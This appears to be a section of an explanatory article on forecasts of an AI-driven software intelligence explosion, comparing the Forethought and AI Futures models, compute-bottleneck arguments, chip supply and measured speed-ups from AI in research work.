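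The value of r determines whether there is an explosion, and its median comes from a chain of adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI researchers more capable, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements after pretraining. They then reduce it to 3 because the compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because software improvements get harder to find. Any of these steps could be wrong by enough to put the median below 1.

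In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden consider only the cost of running a model and put r at 1 to 2. They reach this range by raising an estimate of about 1 to account for distillation, pruning, quantisation, caching and the use of smaller models for easy tasks. This adjustment is the most direct way faster variants enter their model, but it is open to doubt because r describes returns that continue as research effort grows, while quantisation can save only a limited amount.

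### Serial speed against parallel copies

The Forethought model treats 30 times the speed as much more useful than 30 times the copies. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so the model raises the number of copies to the power of 0.6. It then raises total labour to the power of 0.5, because research also needs experiments:

- 30 times as many copies: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 times the pace
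- 30 times the speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times the pace

Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. By the same formula, doubling the speed of every copy has the same effect as having 3.2 times as many copies.

The formula can also help estimate whether an AI company should pay for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode gives up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token. A copy that runs nonstop then costs five times as much per hour, so the same budget pays for a fifth of the copies. The extra speed multiplies the pace of research by 1.58 and having fewer copies multiplies it by 0.62, for a combined factor of 0.98, which is close to break-even. At the original price of six times the standard rate, research would have been about 30% slower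 than with ordinary copies. These results depend heavily on the guessed exponents, but they suggest that serial speed is worth buying only if the premium is small.

After the initial speed-up, the model no longer tracks speed separately. It converts every improvement in cost, speed or ability into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. This avoids double counting in principle, but the conversion rates are uncertain.

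One variant of the model accounts for the time needed to train each new generation. As progress accelerates, training runs have to get shorter, which uses up some of the gains in efficiency. The results hardly change, with a 19% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The delay makes progress accelerate more slowly, but it also makes it slow down more gradually later.

### The AI Futures Model

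The Forethought model starts with AI that can already do the research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts when such AI will arrive. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version of the model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of software task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this made the forecast far too sensitive to one assumption, whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, which develops the time-horizon measure, proposed a model with 8 parameters instead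 of 33. This model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

A revision from mid-2026 mostly relies on a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, the AI Futures Project assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

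The starting value is also uncertain, but it affects the result less than the time-horizon assumption did. With a current uplift of 4, the same calculation would give 13 months. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would give 45 months.

In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The mid-2026 revision shortened the forecasts only slightly. Extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds reassuring. However, the same people chose the parameters for all three extrapolations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

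The revised model also simulates the training run of the leading AI model. A better training method doesn't help the AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. Including this delay makes the forecast progress after automation somewhat slower. Quantisation, speculative decoding and faster chips can help sooner, because a company can apply them to a model it already has.

The AI Futures Project now displays its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of in effective compute. It says it switched because effective compute is defined only relative to some measure of capability, and because a single figure for training compute no longer describes well what determines a model's ability. Both problems also arise with distillation, which can reduce the compute needed for mathematics far more than the compute needed for factual knowledge.

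### If experiments set the pace

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI research also requires running experiments, which take chips and time. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, making the thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double its speed.

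| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The calculation assumes that researchers run the same experiments however well they think. In practice, better thinking can replace some experiments. A researcher with more time to think might choose a more informative experiment, run it on a smaller model or find a bug before it wastes a week. The Forethought model assumes that thinking can replace many experiments, so ten times the thinking speed gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the pace of progress, with no upper limit on the pace as thinking gets faster.

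Economists describe the possibilities between these two cases with a formula called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, it is

pace = (0.5 × T^ρ + 0.5 × X^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

T is the amount of thinking and X the amount of experimentation, both relative to today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If X stays at 1, the formula gives:

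| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the project above) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 (the Forethought model) | 3.2 | 10.0 | no limit |

The three cases differ by less than a factor of two for a tenfold gain, but for the much larger gains in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, the result depends almost entirely on ρ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the middle value to illustrate the economists' argument, and reports that with that value even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

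Nobody has measured ρ well. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got diverging results.

### Can research escape the bottleneck?

One reply to the objection is that the ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit on progress. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one participant accepts this as a strong argument against the simple formula. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Developers use extra chips partly to train larger models, so the number of these experiments they can run may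 not grow.

Another reply is that better software also speeds up the experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. In the project that was half thinking, also doubling the speed of experiments would raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3. Faster variants can contribute directly, since many experiments involve running a model on thousands of problems.

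Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more sceptical of existing estimates. They calculated the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. From 2022 to 2025, efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, OpenAI's compute at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85 (these are continuous rates, so 1.1 means a factor of 3 a year). They gave compute two thirds of the weight because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending:

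1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is close to 1, the threshold for an explosion, but it is the return to increasing labour and compute together. If AI increases only labour, the return falls to a third of that, about 0.3. Other estimates, which measure research input by the number of published papers, are mostly above 1, but Ho and Whitfill find that the same adjustment would put all of them below 1.

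Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for constant compute, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that point and kept their later adjustments, their median r would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Each doubling of software would then take about 23% longer than the one before, so the initial burst of progress would fade.

Some evidence supports the smaller adjustment. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 team expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If progress is proportional to research input, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds implies a slowdown of almost 80%. Both figures are weak, because the first rests on researchers' impressions and the second on the assumption that spending reflects usefulness.

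Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, writes that in standard models, progress can become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. But some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need some way to avoid duplicating work. Progress therefore also depends on "parallelization technology", such as software for coordinating teams of agents.

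If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell's argument implies that extra copies are less valuable, but that serial speed has a special role, because more chips allow more experiments at once but shortening a single chain of steps requires advances such as faster chips.

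Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find. They also call for testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Trammell proposes giving the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when adding agents stops helping. Tests at the scale of a leading model would be hard for anyone except a leading company.

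For now, a rapid rise in the speed and efficiency of AI seems more likely than an equally rapid rise in intelligence from software alone. A company can test a better way of serving a model on one it already has, whereas a more intelligent model usually requires a new training run and perhaps new methods of learning from limited data. A faster model could still become more capable indirectly, through longer reasoning and more practice, but many of the methods for speeding up models have limits.

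### Who gets the chips

Forecasts that predict millions of AI researchers assume that a company has enough chips to run them. The company would also need those chips to serve paying customers and run its own experiments. Such experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, serve a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6. These chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are typical of long coding sessions. Epoch AI estimates potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

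The capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold, so demand roughly triples each year relative to supply. If both trends continue, the price of tokens from large models is likely to rise. The demand figures are rough because they combine large and small models, and much of the growth could come from small ones.

When chips are scarce, faster variants matter mainly because they use fewer chips per token. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly, while the largest models are used for work such as coding that justifies their price. High serial speed becomes harder to justify because it relies on small batches, which produce fewer tokens per chip.

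Building more data centres may not quickly fix a shortage of compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed to build it. These delays could leave companies short of compute just as AI researchers become plentiful.

### Measured effects on research speed

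By mid-2026, AI was already speeding up some of the work at AI companies, though estimates of the effect vary widely. These are the figures that the AI Futures Project considered:

| Source | What it describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study | Coding | 1.04–1.2 |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | All labour in AI research | 1.7 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Coding | 4 (geometric mean) |

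METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated the effect. The median answer in a survey seven months earlier was 1.25, so the uplift has probably grown quickly even if the staff exaggerate. But the two results are hard to compare because the earlier survey covered only 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool.

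Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They merged code that Epoch AI classed as very high effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8% a year later. This is a large increase, but it comes from a single project and measures code production rather than progress in AI.

A large speed-up in coding can produce a much smaller one in research. If coding takes up 55% of the work and becomes four times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1.7 times as fast, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. Experiments reduce the effect further. The Forethought model assumes that progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour that works 1.7 times as fast would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast.
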